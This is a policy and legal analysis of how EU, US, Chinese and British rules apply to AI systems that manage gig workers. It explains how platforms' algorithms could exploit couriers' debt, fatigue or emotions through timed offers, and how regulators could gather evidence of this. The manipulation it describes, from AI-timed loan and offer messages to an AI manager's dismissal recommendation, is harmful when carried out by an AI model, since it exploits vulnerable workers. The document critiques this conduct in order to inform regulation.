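Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission counts extreme poverty and migration status as such situations, and accepts that temporary ones such as unemployment or heavy debt may count. It excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely. By the same reasoning, a dislike of stopping just short of a round number wouldn't count.

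Suppose a platform learns from a courier's messages that she owes money to the man who arranged her visa. It offers her a £300 loan that night, which she can repay only by accepting every order for a month. The ban would probably cover this, because she belongs to a group it protects, the offer changes what she does, and she can no longer refuse an unsafe trip. *Emerging Technology and Labour Exploitation* (Pandya and Storm, 2026), a briefing for Britain's Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, warns of a similar tactic, in which employers use incentives to keep migrant workers who are in debt and push them further into exploitation.

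Low pay is harder to challenge under this article. The driver in the earlier example, who got £9 a trip instead of £11 because she needed money, would lose £5,000 a year if she made ten trips a night on 250 nights. That looks much more like significant harm than $417 does. But the ban requires distorted behaviour, and she might have taken the same trips at £11, in which case the platform has only reduced her pay. The Commission's example of insurers that exploit poorer customers' situation by charging them more suggests a looser reading. A court might not follow it, especially since the Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

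The platform may not know who is in debt, but its program could still learn that drivers accept lower pay in the last week of the month after a bad fortnight. The Commission says that targeting people through a close proxy, such as a postcode, can count as exploitation. Unintended bias doesn't automatically count, but a company exploits people if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely, and does nothing. This gives companies a reason not to examine what their programs have learned. Authorities can weaken that incentive by asking what a company could reasonably have foreseen, which the Commission also treats as relevant.

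### Reading workers' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include self-employed people and job applicants, but it limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. A platform may not infer that a courier is upset from the rhythm of her typing, but the article does not stop it from inferring this from what she writes. An AI manager that deals with workers by text can therefore still use their messages, which are its easiest source of information about how they feel.

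The ban also does not cover fatigue, which the AI Act treats as a physical state. This makes sense for systems that warn tired drivers to rest, but a platform could use the same information to send a courier an offer when they are too tired to think it over. Article 5(1)(a) might still prohibit that. The Commission gives a similar consumer example of manipulation: a system secretly reads people's emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

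Separately from these bans, the AI Act classes many systems that allocate work or evaluate workers as high-risk. Companies will have to keep logs of what those systems do and assign people to oversee them, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, closes part of the gap on emotions. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer that state from other data. It makes no exception for text. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers automated decisions that affect them "in any manner", which should include choosing which message to send them.

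The rule's scope depends largely on what counts as a psychological state. A program that labels a courier "frustrated" clearly breaks the rule, but a contextual bandit doesn't label anybody, so a platform using one could argue that its system only predicts actions and infers nothing about anyone's mind. If courts agree, platforms could go on exploiting workers' weaknesses as long as their systems don't label those weaknesses.

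Another rule is better suited to preventing manipulation. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, platforms may not use automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or endangers their health. An authority wouldn't have to prove deception or significant harm. Delivery deadlines that shrink because riders hurry, as happened in China, would be an obvious case for applying it.

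But the directive defines a "platform worker" as someone who has an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. This rule therefore does not protect genuine contractors, although they are the people a platform has most reason to steer indirectly.

A courier can challenge her employment status. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Authorities must look at how the work is done, including the use of automated systems, regardless of how the contract describes it. A platform that gives orders and penalises refusals would find it hard to rebut the presumption, while one that gets the same hours out of her with well-timed suggestions might find it easier. The directive could therefore give platforms a reason to replace open control with subtler influence.

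The directive also requires human oversight. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through them. Platforms must also have staff who can override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. This could restore some of the refusals that companies lose when they delegate to machines instead of people, as in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

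These rules would help a driver who is about to lose her account, but they do less about the messages a system sends to workers. Evaluations can be two years apart, and a platform that retrains its system every month would go through 24 versions in that time. The directive also covers only platforms that organise work at a customer's request. The Stockholm café with an AI manager probably isn't one, so its baristas would depend on ordinary labour law and the AI Act.

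### A deadline that most countries missed

Most workers in the EU can't yet use the directive's protections. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put them into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden had complied with parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

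The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries that had implemented the law, not including Lithuania, and reported that about half of the others were debating legislation. According to Human Rights Watch, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft by late November. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions warn other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, so some workers may lose protection.

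The European Commission can take governments to court for adopting a directive late. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. A similar fine would do little to help a courier in Berlin, who generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until Germany has adopted it.

The delay could also weaken the AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that complying with other laws can help a company show that it hasn't broken the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation. In a country that hasn't adopted the directive, a platform can make that argument while complying with fewer rules.

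### The United States, China and Britain

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, addressed the gap by treating workers much like consumers. Its *Policy Statement on Enforcement Related to Gig Work* (2022) announced that it would apply its ban on unfair and deceptive practices to gig companies, however they classify their workers. A policy statement only describes what an agency intends, so its value depends on whether later commissioners share that intention.

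Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The $42 million lost by 100,000 couriers might therefore count as substantial injury in the United States, even though the European Commission would look at each courier's $417 loss. But the platform would answer, as Uber did in 2017, that drivers can stop working at any time. An offer that hides the pay until the courier accepts would be easier to challenge, because she couldn't know about the loss in time to avoid it.

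California has focused on dismissals. Its governor vetoed SB 7, a bill to restrict employers' use of automated decisions, in October 2025, but on 30 September 2026 the state adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation before they dismissed the late employee, so that decision might have satisfied such a rule despite the leading question. A rule about dismissals also does not cover a message that keeps someone working.

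Chinese regulators have dealt more directly with what the software requires of workers. They issued instructions to delivery platforms in 2021, and since March 2022 they have required companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Such rules are easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector can compare a deadline with the time the trip takes when the rider obeys traffic laws, without proving what the software learned or what the rider felt.

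In Britain, Pandya and Storm use the term "algorithmic coercion" for systems that give worse shifts to workers who question their payslips or raise safety concerns, without any manager deciding to punish them. They also warn that employers could use AI to sort workers by how likely they are to report exploitation. This would make abuse harder to find, because regulators often depend on complaints. By comparison, the EU's directive forbids platforms from predicting whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union.

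The British briefing warns of risks but creates no new duties. Pandya and Storm describe reports of workers who skip breaks or work at unsafe speeds because of automated monitoring, though they acknowledge having no UK cases of some other dangers, such as employers using AI to falsify records.

### What a regulator would need to see

A regulator who suspected a platform of manipulating couriers would need different records for each part of the case.

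| What the regulator has to show | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| The software chose the message for its effect | The objective, and the predicted effect of each message it could have sent |
| It singled out susceptible people | Who received each message, when, and what the system knew about them |
| People would otherwise have decided differently | Experiments in which chance determined who got the message |
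| The harm was significant | Hours, accidents, and earnings after costs |

Under the directive, authorities can ask a platform which data and main parameters its automated decisions rely on, how important each one is, and how workers' behaviour affects the result. The answers could reveal signs of manipulation. For example, a platform would have trouble explaining why it used a courier's distance from a round number as a main parameter. But the directive doesn't require platforms to disclose a system's objective, the messages it sent or the results of experiments, so a regulator would need other powers to get them.

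The AI Act's postponed duties should help by requiring companies to keep logs of high-risk systems, usually for at least six months. But a platform that keeps logs for only six months and evaluates its system every two years could have deleted three quarters of them before each evaluation.

Evidence can also disappear as the program learns. At first, a bandit algorithm sends many messages at random, so an investigator can compare similar couriers who did and didn't get the $150 line. Once the program has learned which couriers the line works on, it sends the line to nearly all of them, leaving few similar couriers who didn't get it. Regulators could solve this by requiring platforms to send no message in a random 5% of cases. A platform that makes a million offers a day would produce 50,000 comparison cases a day at little cost to itself.

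Under the AI Act, the European Commission requires regulators to show only a plausible causal link, and accepts harm that is reasonably likely but hasn't happened yet. It also says a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about this link, but doesn't say in whose favour. If records are missing, an authority might treat that as grounds for suspicion, but a court might decide that the authority hadn't made its case.

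The best-known cases against platforms have involved simpler questions than whether a true message exploited a worker's weakness. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charge that it had kept tips meant for Flex drivers. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to explain automated decisions about its drivers.

Under the AI Act, anyone can complain about a suspected breach of Article 5, and a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a courier who complains about the $150 message would usually have only a screenshot of a true statement, and the regulator would have to get the rest of the evidence from the company.
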